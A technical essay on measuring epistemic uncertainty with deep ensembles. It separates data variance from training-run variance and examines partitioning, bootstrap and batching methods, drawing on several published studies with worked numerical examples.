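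Kirsch also took 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and regrouped them in steps, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. Disagreement between groups fell on photographs of house numbers, which the networks had never seen in training, and the score became somewhat worse at distinguishing these photographs from CIFAR-10 images. Kirsch attributes the worse detection to the collapse in disagreement, but dividing every score by the same number would not change the ranking of the images or the AUROC. The number of groups also fell from 24 to two, and a variance calculated from two averages is extremely noisy, which probably explains part of the decline. The toy experiment avoids this problem by always using ten groups.

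If the groups are trained on separate data, adding members reduces the disagreement between group averages only to A. Averaging many members on each of three partitions would still leave the differences that come from their examples. The remaining disagreement can be useful for studying data variance, but it underestimates the uncertainty of a single training run.

Kirsch suggests that something similar happens inside large networks, where many units may act like an ensemble that the final layer averages. He trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits and compared their mutual information on pictures of clothing with that on pictures of digits. The average gap fell from 0.188 to 0.100 when he made the networks 128 times wider. But the AUROC for telling the two apart rose from 0.824 to 0.848, so the scale of the scores shrank without harming their ranking. He also extracted ten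 sub-networks from one wide network, and their disagreement came close to that of ten separately trained networks. He says this is consistent with his explanation but does not prove it.

His appeal to the theory of infinitely wide networks is weaker. He says that all initial weights lead to the same function in this limit, but the formula Huang and colleagues derive for such networks still contains the random function the network computed before training. Training corrects that function near the examples but can leave differences between networks elsewhere, so infinite width alone does not make B zero.

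### What deep ensembles leave out

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman make the most direct case that a deep ensemble's disagreement does not capture all epistemic uncertainty. They divide it into five parts. Two are data variance and training-run variance. Approximation error arises when no model of the chosen type can represent the truth. Estimation bias is a systematic error due to limited data and to regularisation, the techniques that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. The last part comes from a difference between the training data and the data on which people use the model. They argue that a deep ensemble's score contains only training-run variance, even with unlimited members. This is the 1 × M case of the formula, and the mathematics is not in doubt.

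Their argument about bias concerns networks that predict both a value and the amount of noise around it. Such a network learns the noise from its own squared errors. If its predicted value is always 0.3 too low for some inputs, the squared errors there are larger by 0.09 on average, and the learned noise variance is too high by the same amount. Error from missing knowledge then counts as aleatoric uncertainty. All the members can share this bias, so their disagreement stays low while their average noise estimate rises.

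To demonstrate both problems, the researchers used a one-input curve that oscillates quickly with almost no noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. As a reference, they used their 200 simulated networks, a 20 × 10 configuration. In the difficult left-hand region, a ten-member deep ensemble missed the true curve, overestimated the noise and showed little disagreement. With 100 training examples, the average variance over the test inputs was 0.041 for the reference and 0.007 for the ensemble. With 500, it was 0.013 and 0.004. The ensemble's average deviation from the true curve with 100 examples was 0.147, which when squared is about three times the ensemble's variance.

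The missing data variance probably explains only part of the gap between 0.041 and 0.007. Jiménez and colleagues report that training-run variance was the larger component of the reference at almost every input. If that holds with 100 examples, B should average at least 0.02, and a ten-member ensemble should score about 0.018. Differences in training may also have contributed to the gap, since the reference networks trained for 500 passes through the data, while the paper lists 50, 250 and 500 passes for the ensemble.

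For a test on real data they predicted the duration of New York taxi trips. They cut 1.2 million records into 100 partitions of 12,067 and trained five networks on each, a 100 × 5 configuration. The deep ensemble's members also trained on 1% of the records, so the amount of data per member was practically equal. Their published differences imply these averages:

| Quantity | Average variance |
|---|---|
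| Reference, all 500 networks | 0.0129 |
| Reference, within partitions | 0.0096 |
| Reference, remainder | 0.0033 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.0083 |

The deep ensemble's uncertainty estimate was 64% of the total reference and 86% of its within-partition part, which supports the claim that the ensemble mainly captures variance between training runs. The estimate was below the total reference at about 80% of test inputs according to the text, or 70% according to a figure caption.

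How much data variance it missed is less clear. The remainder of 0.0033 would be 26% of the total, but with only five networks per partition, it may include leftover training-run variance. If the variance within each partition was calculated by dividing the sum of squares by 5, it captures only 80% of the training-run variance B. The true B would then be 0.0120, leaving 0.0009 for the data variance A, or about 7% of the total. If the divisor was 4, the original estimate of 0.0033 stands, which is almost four times as large.

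The researchers recommend checking for bias separately and treating epistemic uncertainty estimates as lower bounds. That treatment is reasonable for a deep ensemble's average score, but it fails for individual inputs, since the taxi ensemble exceeded the reference for 20% to 30% of them. It also fails for some other methods, such as a Laplace approximation, which on the artificial curve with 100 examples gave an average variance of 4.2, a hundred times the reference.

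Jain and Bates reached a similar conclusion about which part deep ensembles capture. They randomly reweighted the training examples to imitate new datasets, trained an ensemble on each version, and split the mutual information into a part between versions and a part between seeds. They used 25 versions with 25 seeds each, except on ImageNet (1.28 million photographs), where they used ten of each. Unless they corrected for the number of seeds, the part between versions again includes leftover variance from training runs. Under the two-level model, with equal numbers of versions and seeds, this variance adds about 1/M to the ratio. The last column excludes that amount.

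| Task | Training examples | Data part as a share of seed part | Share after subtracting 1/M |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,280,000 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| News articles by topic | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

An ordinary deep ensemble's score was 84% to 98% of the seed part, with a rank correlation of at least 0.94. Seeds therefore mattered more than data in all four tasks, but for the 900 skin lesions, a deep ensemble would miss more than a third of the combined variation. The ratio depends on the method used to simulate new data. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.11 to 0.24 with ordinary bootstrap samples. With random weights and only 5% of the CIFAR-10 data, it was 0.21.

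Training-run variance can also be small. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined ensembles of networks that learn from graphs, such as molecules or social networks. The members trained on the same data and differed only in their initial weights and in how examples were grouped during training. Their disagreement fell to nearly zero, while the estimated aleatoric uncertainty remained relatively large. The study attributes the ensembles' modest gains almost entirely to more accurate predictions. A score near zero here means that B is small, but A could be any size.

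### Whether a Bayesian needs data variance

The argument against deep ensembles so far is frequentist because it depends on how predictions would vary if someone collected the data again. A Bayesian can object that there is only one dataset and nobody will collect it again, so the relevant uncertainty is the posterior, the range of models that remain plausible given that dataset. On this view, deep ensembles correctly omit variation across imaginary datasets.

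To test the objection, suppose we estimate a temperature by averaging 25 readings whose noise has a variance of 1. Across repeated sets of 25 readings, the average has a variance of 1/25, or 0.04. Calculating an average involves no random choices, so B is zero and A is 0.04. Five "members" with the same 25 readings would give identical answers, so their disagreement would be zero. A Bayesian who considers all temperatures equally plausible beforehand would reject that score, as a frequentist would, because the posterior from that one set of readings alone also has a variance of 0.04.

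By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under standard conditions and with enough data, a posterior is as wide as the spread of best-fitting models across datasets. Jain and Bates use this result to prove that mutual information from bootstrapped models approaches the Bayesian value as the dataset grows. In a simulation with a simple yes-or-no model, 100 bootstrap fits and 100 posterior draws gave almost the same epistemic uncertainty for every input.

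They then argue that deep ensembles approximate the Bayesian value because the seed part dominates the bootstrap estimate. This step is weaker than the theorem, which assumes that the data determine a single best setting of the model and that training finds it. If that were true of neural networks, all seeds would give the same answer and a deep ensemble's score would be zero. Training-run variance exists because the assumption fails, so the theorem cannot show that B has the size a Bayesian wants. Jain and Bates call the assumption tenuous for deep networks.

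*Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) describes an ensemble as a crude approximation that replaces the posterior with a few points but reaches separate regions of plausible models that other approximations miss. This is a good reason to expect B to contain some of the posterior's spread when a network has many equally good solutions, but no reason to expect it to contain the right amount.

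Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) go further in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, claiming that a deep ensemble is an exact posterior. A Bayesian normally fixes a prior, a distribution over models, before seeing the data, whereas empirical Bayes learns the prior from the data. If the prior can take any form, the one that makes the data most probable puts all its weight on the best-fitting models. These models all fit equally well, so updating on the data does not change their weights, and the posterior equals the prior. If training succeeds, the members of a deep ensemble are a sample of such models.

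The proof is sound, but it doesn't determine how much the members should disagree. It holds for any distribution over the best-fitting models, including one that puts all the weight on a single network and so has no disagreement. In the temperature example there is only one best-fitting value, so this exact posterior would have a variance of zero instead of 0.04. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that one could call such priors too strong, because they trivialise Bayesian inference, and that the result does not identify which prior gives the best uncertainty estimates.

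The connection is looser when the prior is fixed in advance. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) builds on an earlier finding that even infinitely wide networks, trained on squared error with different seeds, do not have the spread of a Gaussian-process posterior, the natural Bayesian counterpart for such networks. Its method adds a random, untrainable function to each member, which gives the ensemble a posterior interpretation in the infinite-width limit. The paper proves that the corrected ensemble makes more conservative predictions than the standard one, so ordinary deep ensembles are overconfident by this Bayesian standard too.

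The objection therefore doesn't justify leaving A out, because a Bayesian who rejects the frequentist reason for wanting it still needs, in well-behaved models, a number of the same size. The objection is stronger against using partitions to measure A. Someone with 9,000 examples wants the uncertainty left after training on all of them, but nine partitions show how predictions vary between datasets of 1,000. In the large-sample theory of Jain and Bates, this uncertainty is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so the partitions would overstate it by a factor of nine.

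## What happens when each partition leaves a member less data

Splitting n examples into S partitions leaves each member with n/S of them. Each member is usually less accurate than a model trained on all the data, and its predictions depend more on which examples it received. The members therefore disagree more than full-data models would, so their disagreement score needs converting before it describes the model that people will use.

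Votes have the same problem. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), the share of members that vote for an answer approximates the probability that a model trained on a random dataset of n/S examples would give it. Suppose nine members train on 1,000 examples each, and four of them call a harmless skin lesion cancerous. Another model trained on 1,000 examples would have roughly a 44% chance of making the same mistake, but the vote is a poor guide to that chance for a model trained on all 9,000.

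### Converting the score to the full dataset

The conversion is simple when data variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples. Suppose 90 temperature readings have a noise variance of 1. Their average has a variance of 1/90, or 0.011. If we split the readings into three partitions of 30, each partition's average has a variance of 1/30, or 0.033. The corrected variance between the three averages is therefore, on average, three times the variance of the 90-reading average, so we divide it by three. Jain and Bates's large-sample result implies that the same divisor works for the Jensen-Shannon score when the members' predictions are close together.

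Neural networks also have training-run variance, which complicates the division. Let A now be the data variance of a model trained on all n examples, and B the training-run variance. If B does not depend on the amount of data, an ensemble with one member per partition has an expected corrected variance of S × A + B. Dividing by S gives

A + B/S

This is less than A + B, the variance of a single network trained on the full data, but it is exactly the variance of the average of S such networks. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, use this to estimate how uncertain a deep ensemble's averaged prediction is. They train one network on each partition and divide the variance by S. Averaging M networks on each partition would instead give A + B/(SM), which is too small.

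Estimating the variance of a single full-data network requires separating the data variance from the training-run variance, because only the data variance shrinks with more data. In the 3 × 3 example of the previous section, the data variance at the partition size was about 0.0067, and dividing it by three gives 0.0022. Adding the training-run variance of 0.010 gives an estimate of 0.0122. Dividing the total variance of 0.0167 by three would give 0.0056, less than half as much.

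Huang and colleagues checked these assumptions in a simulation where they could draw unlimited datasets. With eight input features, increasing the training data from 200 to 1,000 examples barely changed the training-run variance, from 0.00093 to 0.00092. The data variance fell from 0.00047 to 0.00013, a factor of 3.6 instead of the expected 5. Their estimate from five partitions of the 1,000 examples was 0.00033, close to the true A + B/5 of 0.00031. A single variance estimate from five networks has a typical error of 71%, so the published estimates are presumably averages over many repetitions. A user with one dataset is unlikely to get this close.

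Training-run variance can change more than this with the amount of data. On the artificial curve that Jiménez and colleagues used, a deep ensemble's variance nearly halved with five times as many examples. If B shrinks with more data, adding back the B measured on small partitions overstates the uncertainty of the network trained on all the data.

The balance between A and B also shifts with dataset size. In the taxi experiment, each network trained on 1% of the 1.2 million records. If data variance kept falling as 1/n, it would be a hundred times smaller for networks trained on all the records, while training-run variance might hardly change. Networks trained on partitions can therefore show noticeable data variance even when networks trained on the full dataset would show almost none.

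### When dividing by S gives the wrong answer

For many models, data variance falls more slowly than 1/n. If it falls as 1/√n, splitting the data into nine partitions triples it, and dividing by nine, as the 1/n rule requires, gives a third of the true full-data variance. If the variance is proportional to n^(−α), the right divisor for S partitions is S^α. Training members on two partition sizes gives an estimate of α. If the average data variance over many inputs is 0.030 with 1,000 examples and 0.0125 with 3,000, tripling the data divides the variance by 2.4, so α is about 0.8. Tripling again to 9,000 examples should then give about 0.0052. This extrapolation assumes that α stays constant, and it needs many partitions or many inputs because each variance estimate is noisy.

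Dividing the variance by the number of partitions doesn't work for rare topics. Suppose only one document in the dataset mentions a certain fact. With three partitions, one member learns the fact and gives the right answer a probability of 0.95, while the other two give it 0.20. The corrected variance is 0.19, and dividing by three leaves 0.06, a standard deviation of 0.25. But every network trained on the full data would have seen the document, so different runs might all give the right answer a probability of about 0.95. Random partitions spread rare topics less evenly than common ones. If three examples cover a topic, there is a 78% chance that at least one of three partitions gets none of them.

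Bias can also grow as the data shrink, and no divisor corrects for that. Regularisation, for instance, often pulls predictions towards a default value. Imagine a method that adds ten imaginary readings of 15 °C to the real ones before averaging, when the true temperature is 25 °C and the readings again have a noise variance of 1:

| Real readings | Average estimate | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
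| 90 | 24.0 °C | −1.0 °C | 0.0090 |
| 30 | 22.5 °C | −2.5 °C | 0.0188 |

Dividing the variance of the estimates from the 30-reading partitions by three gives 0.0063, about 30% too low, because the imaginary readings reduce the variance more in the small partitions than in the large dataset. The bias is a bigger problem because the three partitions all give estimates close to 22.5 °C and so hardly disagree. Averaging them does not remove the 2.5 °C error. Similarly, if a skill takes 5,000 examples to learn and each partition has only 3,000, all members may fail in the same way and produce a low uncertainty score for a question that the full-data model can answer.

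Jensen-Shannon scores can also reach their ceiling of ln K. Three members at the ceiling score 1.10 nats, however small their partitions are. Dividing that score by three gives 0.37 nats, but the result reflects the ceiling more than the uncertainty of a full-data model.

### Confidence intervals from batching

The 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues builds the division by S into a confidence interval, a range that should contain the target value for, say, 95% of the datasets that someone might have collected. It deals with networks that predict a quantity. The interval should reflect only data variance, so the method first removes the training-run variance from each network:

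1. Draw random initial weights and train a network on the data as usual.
2. Find the average output of untrained networks for each training input. In theory it is zero for very wide networks with standard initial weights. Otherwise one can average many untrained networks, which costs little.
3. Replace the real labels with these averages and train a second network on them, starting from the same initial weights as the first.
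4. For a new input, take the second network's prediction and subtract the average untrained output. The remainder is the deviation that these particular initial weights caused, so subtract it from the first network's prediction.

This works because a trained network of infinite width outputs what it did before training plus a correction that is linear in the labels. The initial weights shift the prediction by the same amount whatever the labels are, and the second network measures that shift. If the networks are wide enough and train to convergence on squared error, using all the data in every step, the corrected prediction is exactly the average over all possible initial weights. In a test with 16 input features and 512 examples, the mean squared error was 0.0042 for one network, 0.0021 for the average of five and 0.0016 for one corrected pair. The networks in these tests were unusually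 wide, since each hidden layer had 32 neurons for every training example, and the theory doesn't cover ordinary classifiers or language models.

The batching method applies this correction to each partition:

1. Split the data into S equal partitions, which the paper calls batches.
2. Train a corrected pair of networks on each partition, and use it to predict the value for the new input.
3. Calculate the mean of the S predictions and their corrected variance V.
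4. Report the mean plus or minus t × √(V/S).

V estimates the data variance at the partition size, and dividing it by S scales it to the full dataset. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom. It widens the interval because V is a rough estimate.

Suppose three partitions predict 20, 21 and 22 °C. Then V is 1 and √(V/3) is 0.58. For three partitions t is 4.30, so the interval is 21 ± 2.5, or 18.5 to 23.5 °C. If we knew the variance exactly, the multiplier would be 1.96 and the interval would be 19.9 to 22.1 °C. Using 1.96 with an estimated variance gives an interval that is too narrow and contains the target only 81% of the time.

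| Partitions (S) | Examples per member if n = 9,000 | 95% multiplier (t) | Average width compared with a known variance | Actual coverage if one uses 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,500 | 12.7 | 5.2 times | 70% |
| 3 | 3,000 | 4.30 | 1.9 times | 81% |
| 5 | 1,800 | 2.78 | 1.3 times | 88% |
| 10 | 900 | 2.26 | 1.1 times | 92% |

These figures assume normally distributed predictions and no bias. Going from two partitions to three makes the interval much narrower, while going from five to ten narrows it by less than a fifth and halves the data for each member. Huang and colleagues warn in their earlier paper that too few partitions give an imprecise variance, and that too many make each partition so small that the normal approximation breaks down.

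### The cheap bootstrap

The cheap bootstrap avoids small partitions. It trains one corrected pair of networks on the full data and another pair on each of R bootstrap samples. To get the interval's half-width, it averages the squared distances of the R bootstrap predictions from the full-data prediction, takes the square root and multiplies by t with R degrees of freedom. It does not divide further by R or S, because every bootstrap sample is as large as the original dataset. The interval is centred on the full-data prediction, so it avoids the shift that the extra bias of small partitions causes in batching.

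A single bootstrap sample is enough in principle, for a total of two pairs (four networks), but the multiplier is again 12.7. For the same number of pairs, both methods have the same multiplier, but batching takes less computing time because each pair trains on only part of the data.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on simulated data with 2 to 16 input features and 128 to 1,024 examples. For each of the 16 settings they drew 100 new datasets and counted how often the interval contained the true value at one test point:

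| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Batching | 95–99% | 92–96% |
| Cheap bootstrap | 97–100% | 94–99% |
| Dropout | 86–99% | 80–97% |

The intervals from batching and the cheap bootstrap were, if anything, slightly too wide. The batching intervals were 20% to 36% narrower than those from the cheap bootstrap. With two input features, their average width fell from 0.044 to 0.015, a factor of 2.9, when the number of examples rose from 128 to 1,024. If the variance shrinks as 1/n, the width should fall by a factor of 2.8.

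This test was easy because the curve was smooth, the noise was tiny, and the only test point lay in the middle of the data, where a network has little bias even with few examples. Coverage was lower in a few additional experiments. The researchers recommend the cheap bootstrap for small datasets and batching for large ones. In the 2023 paper, they also replace two assumptions from the 2021 draft that they came to consider too restrictive. One is that data variation and training-run variation are uncorrelated. The simpler method, which uses one ordinary network per partition, relies on those assumptions.

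### Why bootstrap training hurt neural ensembles

Bootstrap samples are larger than partitions, but about 37% of the examples are missing from each one, and tests over the past decade show that even this loss matters. Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015), in *Why M Heads are Better than One*, trained ensembles of four or five image classifiers in three ways. They varied only the initial weights, only the bootstrap sample, or both. The table gives the accuracy of the averaged prediction in per cent:

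| Images and network | One network | Different initial weights | Bootstrap samples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 77.1 | 80.7 | 78.4 | 79.0 |
| CIFAR-100, Network in Network | 60.2 | 66.5 | 62.1 | 61.7 |
| ImageNet, CaffeNet | 56.8 | 59.9 | 57.5 | 57.4 |
| ImageNet, Network in Network | 58.9 | 64.1 | 55.0 | 60.5 |

Ensembles whose members trained on the full data from different initial weights performed best in every comparison. According to the paper, every ensemble improved on its single network, but in the last row of the paper's table, the bootstrap ensemble is almost four points worse than one network trained on all the data.

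Lee and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with 31,500 images, 63% of the original 50,000, and no duplicates to test whether the missing or the duplicated images had lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the missing images were the main cause.

For 89.9% of the CIFAR-10 images, at least one of the four bootstrap members was right, the same share as for members with different initial weights, so the lost accuracy did not come from a lack of variety. The researchers suspect that the bootstrap members were too confident in their wrong answers, which pulled the average in the wrong direction. Such members would also raise a disagreement score without making it describe the full-data model any better.

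Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also blamed the missing examples. They added that bagging makes sense for models whose training has a single best solution, because such models have no other source of variety. Neural networks already get variety from their random seeds, so bagging leaves them with less data for little benefit.

*Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?* (Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran, 2020) tested this explanation further by adjusting for the number of unique examples. Bootstrap ensembles still had no benefit over simpler ones. This is compatible with the result for 31,500 images. Missing data can explain why bootstrap ensembles do worse than simpler ones, but correcting for it doesn't make them do better, because variation in the data adds little to the variety that seeds already provide. The test covered only small ensembles on tasks with little label noise, where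 data variance probably matters least.

Newer and larger networks show the same loss of accuracy. In *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, Hauptvogel and Igel (2024) compared bootstrap and full-data ensembles for seven combinations of network and dataset, and the bootstrap ensembles were less accurate in all seven. When each member's weight in the ensemble was tuned on separate data, the loss was 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, and 1.8 to 2.2 points on CIFAR-100, which has 500. It was 1.7 points for photographs of the retina and 0.3 points for film reviews.

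Most of these experiments measured accuracy, so they do not prove that bootstrap members give poor uncertainty estimates. A team could take its answers from a model trained on all the data and use the weaker members only to estimate uncertainty. Still, with five disjoint partitions, each member has far less data to train on than a bootstrap member does, so it should lose more accuracy.

### Accuracy with more and more partitions

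Much of what is known about the drawbacks of disjoint partitions comes from work that uses them for purposes other than measuring uncertainty. In *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016), one "teacher" model trains on each partition, and a new model learns from the teachers' votes after noise is added, which limits how much the new model can reveal about any one person's record. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) uses partitions to defend against data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training examples. Each example affects only one member, so an attacker who tampers with a few examples can change only a few votes.

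The most detailed measurements come from *Machine Unlearning* (2019), which splits the data so that deleting one person's record requires retraining only one member. On three simple tasks (handwritten digits, house numbers and shopping records), the ensemble lost more than five percentage points of accuracy with more than 20 partitions. At 20 partitions, each member still trained on about 3,000 digits or 30,000 house numbers.

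The loss in accuracy was much larger on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1,280 images for each. One network trained on all the data put the right class first for 76.2% of the images. Partitioned ensembles that decided by vote were on average 18.8 points worse. The loss was 16.1 points when an answer counted as right if the correct class was among the top five. Averaging the members' probabilities instead of counting votes reduced the first loss by 1.7 points and the second by 4.4, because a vote ignores each member's second and third choices.

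*Machine Unlearning* attributes the difference between tasks to the number of examples per class in each partition. Twenty partitions of ImageNet leave about 64 images per class, compared with 300 per digit in the handwriting data. This fits the results of Hauptvogel and Igel, where the dataset with fewer images per class lost more. It also suggests that a dataset's total size is a poor guide to how many partitions it can support, because even a million examples may not be enough if each answer depends on only a few of them.

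The combined ensemble was always more accurate than a single network trained on one partition, so its accuracy understates how much weaker the individual members are. A disagreement score depends on the members' individual predictions, so it does not benefit from averaging them.

Starting from a pretrained model considerably reduces the loss of accuracy. When each member was pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on one of ten partitions of CIFAR-100, the ensemble was about four points less accurate than a single model with all the CIFAR-100 data, and less than one point worse in top-five accuracy. This case is more relevant to language models, since people usually fine-tune a pretrained model on a smaller dataset. But the members then share everything they learned in pretraining, so their disagreement reflects only the data variance of the fine-tuning examples.

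One clear advantage of partitions is that they reduce the computation needed for training. *Machine Unlearning* confirmed that training time is proportional to the number of examples. If all networks make the same number of passes through their data, training nine members on a ninth of the data each therefore takes about as much computation as training one network on all of it. Training nine members on the full data takes nine times as much.

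### Random and topic-based partitions

The discussion so far assumes random partitions. Each partition is then a random sample of the whole dataset, so disagreement between members shows how much a prediction depends on which examples each member happened to get. If the data is partitioned by topic or origin instead, disagreement also reflects differences between those topics or origins.

Suppose 9,000 patient records come equally from three hospitals. In a random split into three, each member trains on about 1,000 records from every hospital. If we split by hospital, each member trains on 3,000 records from one place, and the disagreement also includes real differences between the hospitals' patients and equipment. For a disease that only one hospital treats, two of the three members make predictions without having trained on any cases. Dividing the disagreement by three doesn't give the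 uncertainty of a model trained on all the records, because that model learns from all three hospitals.

The split by hospital is more useful if the model will be used in a fourth hospital, because it shows how much predictions vary with the hospital that supplied the data. A random split hides that variation by giving every member the same mixture of hospitals. The uncertainty from this variation decreases when more hospitals contribute, but not much when the same three send more records.

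Related examples can also make a random split misleading. If a dataset contains several scans of each patient or many copies of the same web page, random assignment puts near-duplicates into different partitions. The members then agree more than they would if their data were independent. Keeping each patient's scans or each page's copies in a single partition avoids this problem. *Deep Partition Aggregation* assigns each example to a partition using a fixed function of its content, which keeps exact copies together but can still separate near-duplicates.

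Unequal partition sizes may also lower accuracy. In one experiment on house numbers, *Machine Unlearning* grouped examples by how likely their owners were to request deletion, using three invented countries with different deletion rates. The resulting 19 partitions differed in size and gave 94.4% accuracy, compared with 95.7% for uniform partitions. The countries were invented, so the loss probably comes from the uneven sizes and is weak evidence about splitting by topic. Uneven sizes make the rescaling harder as well, because each member's data variance corresponds to a different amount of data.

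### Fresh data for every member

Dividing a fixed dataset is unnecessary if new examples are easy to produce, for example with a physics simulator or by having a large model label new inputs. Three members can then train on separate sets of 9,000 examples, 27,000 in total. Their data variance is that of a model trained on 9,000 examples, so it needs no rescaling. The members are also no weaker than the model whose uncertainty they estimate.

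Experiments that split a fixed dataset and experiments that add fresh data for each partition can use the same S × M notation but measure different things. Going from three partitions to nine cuts each member's data to a third when the dataset is fixed, whereas with fresh data it triples the total and each member keeps the same amount. A study that adds partitions of constant size therefore shows the benefit of more independent data without the drawback of less data per member, which a team with a fixed dataset would face.

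If all 27,000 examples are available at deployment, however, a single model could train on all of them. The members' data variance would then be about three times too large for that model and would again need to be divided by S. Generated data also vary only within the limits of their generator. If a simulator leaves out air resistance, every dataset it generates will too, and the members will agree on trajectories that are too long.

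## Dividing a fixed number of training runs between partitions and repeats

Suppose a team can do K training runs and wants to know how much a network's prediction for one input would vary with new data and a new seed. In the two-level model, this variance is A + B, where A is the data variance and B is the training-run variance. The team must choose the number of partitions S and the number of runs M on each, with S × M = K. More partitions give better information about A, while repeated runs on one partition make it possible to distinguish A from B.

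### Nine runs with equal data per member

The estimate combines the two numbers that separated A from B earlier. V_between, the corrected variance of the partition means, averages A + B/M, and V_within, the average corrected variance inside the partitions, averages B. (Analysis of variance, or ANOVA, works with M × V_between and V_within under the name "mean squares".) The sum

V_between + (1 − 1/M) × V_within

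therefore has an expected value of exactly A + B. If the partition terms and run terms are normally distributed, and B is the same in every partition, the variance of this estimate is

2(A + B/M)²/(S − 1) + 2B²(M − 1)/(M²S)

The first term is noise in V_between and the second is noise in V_within.

This example uses nine runs with A = B = 1, so the true total is 2. Every member gets the same number of examples in every layout. For 3 × 3, the two terms are 1.78 and 0.15, so the standard error is √(1.78 + 0.15) = 1.39, or 69% of the total. For 9 × 1, only the first term remains, and it equals 1, so the standard error is 50% of the total. The corrected variance of a 1 × 9 ensemble estimates only B, so it averages 1 instead of 2, with a noise variance of 0.25. Its root-mean-square error is √(1 + 0.25) = 1.12, or 56% of the total, mostly from bias.

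So 3 × 3 comes last, although it is the only one of the three that can separate A from B. V_between is computed from only three partition means, so it has two degrees of freedom and a relative error of 100%, and it accounts for 92% of the estimate's variance. Extra repeats hardly help, since a 3 × 300 ensemble still has an error of 50%, which is no more precise here than nine runs on nine partitions. An estimate of A alone from 3 × 3 is negative 21% of the time, even though A is as large as B.

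Part of the loss comes from requiring an unbiased estimate. The corrected variance of all nine pooled members is too low on average, at 0.75A + B, but it gives the noisy partition means less weight. Its error is 56%, the same as for 1 × 9.

The same formula applies to larger experiments. If A and B were equal, the 20 × 10 reference that Jiménez and colleagues simulated would have an error of about 18% per input, compared with 10% for 200 networks each trained on its own dataset. They still needed the repeats to show the two variances separately.

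### How the ranking depends on A and B

The next table keeps B at 1 and changes A. It gives the root-mean-square error as a share of A + B:

| | 1 × 9 | 3 × 3, unbiased | 3 × 3, pooled | 9 × 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0.1 | 46% | 53% | 49% | 50% |
| A = 1 | 56% | 69% | 56% | 50% |
| A = 10 | 91% | 94% | 74% | 50% |

When A is small, 1 × 9 does better because it leaves out little of the variance and uses all nine runs to estimate the larger part, B. It beats 9 × 1 whenever A is less than two thirds of B. In the four tasks that Jain and Bates measured, the data part was 0.07 to 0.62 times the seed part, which is below that threshold. Their ratios are based on average mutual information rather than variances for single inputs, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that a plain deep ensemble could often be the better use of nine runs for scoring one input.

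With A = 10, a 1 × 9 ensemble almost always gives a score near 1 when the true value is 11. The unbiased 3 × 3 estimate is right on average but varies so much that its error is slightly larger. Neither is much more useful than estimating zero for every input, which would have an error of 100%. With nine runs, the unbiased 3 × 3 estimate has a larger root-mean-square error than 1 × 9 for every ratio of A to B.

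This ranking assumes that the score is for one input. Averaging over a test set cancels part of the noise but none of the bias. With A = B, a 1 × 9 ensemble remains 50% too low on average however many inputs there are. The 3 × 3 estimate has no such bias, and its average becomes the more accurate of the two once the test set is worth about two independent inputs. (Even with shared members, a test set is usually worth more than that.)

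The table's other assumption is that new partitions are free. Where they are, repeats only add noise to an estimate of the total. For a large number of runs the variance of the unbiased estimate is approximately

(2/K) × (M × A² + 2AB + B²)

which is smallest at M = 1.

### When the partitions come from one dataset

Now suppose the team has one dataset and must split it. A and B again describe a network trained on all the data. Under the 1/n rule for data variance, and with B constant, the members of S partitions have a data variance of S × A. The unbiased estimate for a full-data network becomes

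V_between/S + (1 − 1/K) × V_within

with a variance of

2(A + B/K)²/(S − 1) + 2B²(1 − 1/K)²/(K − S)

Repeats are now worth something, because only the data part needs rescaling and a 9 × 1 ensemble cannot separate it. If A = B = 1, the corrected variance of 9 × 1 averages 10, and dividing it by nine gives 1.11 instead of 2. The errors, with the 9 × 1 variance divided by nine, are:

| | 1 × 9 | 3 × 3 | 9 × 1 |
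|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0.1 | 46% | 50% | 81% |
| A = 1 | 56% | 61% | 52% |
| A = 10 | 91% | 92% | 47% |

With A = 0.1, the 9 × 1 layout falls from second to last by a wide margin, because the division removes most of the variance that matters. With A = 10, it is clearly the best layout, because nearly all of the variance should be divided.

Nine runs can be divided into several partitions with repeats only as 3 × 3, but ten runs allow 5 × 2. With A = B = 1, the 5 × 2 layout has an error of 48%, compared with 52% for 10 × 1 and 55% for 1 × 10. Two runs per partition are enough to estimate B, and five partitions give V_between four degrees of freedom, compared with two for 3 × 3. With A = 0.1, though, 1 × 10 again has a lower error, at 44% compared with 53% for 5 × 2.

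All these figures depend on the 1/n rule. If data variance falls more slowly, the partitioned estimates are too low, but the 1 × K score does not change.

### The same problem in nested simulation

Researchers who simulate financial risk faced this allocation problem well before deep ensembles existed. In a nested simulation, an outer loop draws scenarios, such as states of the economy, and an inner loop runs several simulations within each scenario to estimate its average outcome. Researchers often want to estimate the variance of these averages between scenarios. If partitions are the scenarios and seeds are the inner runs, that variance is A.

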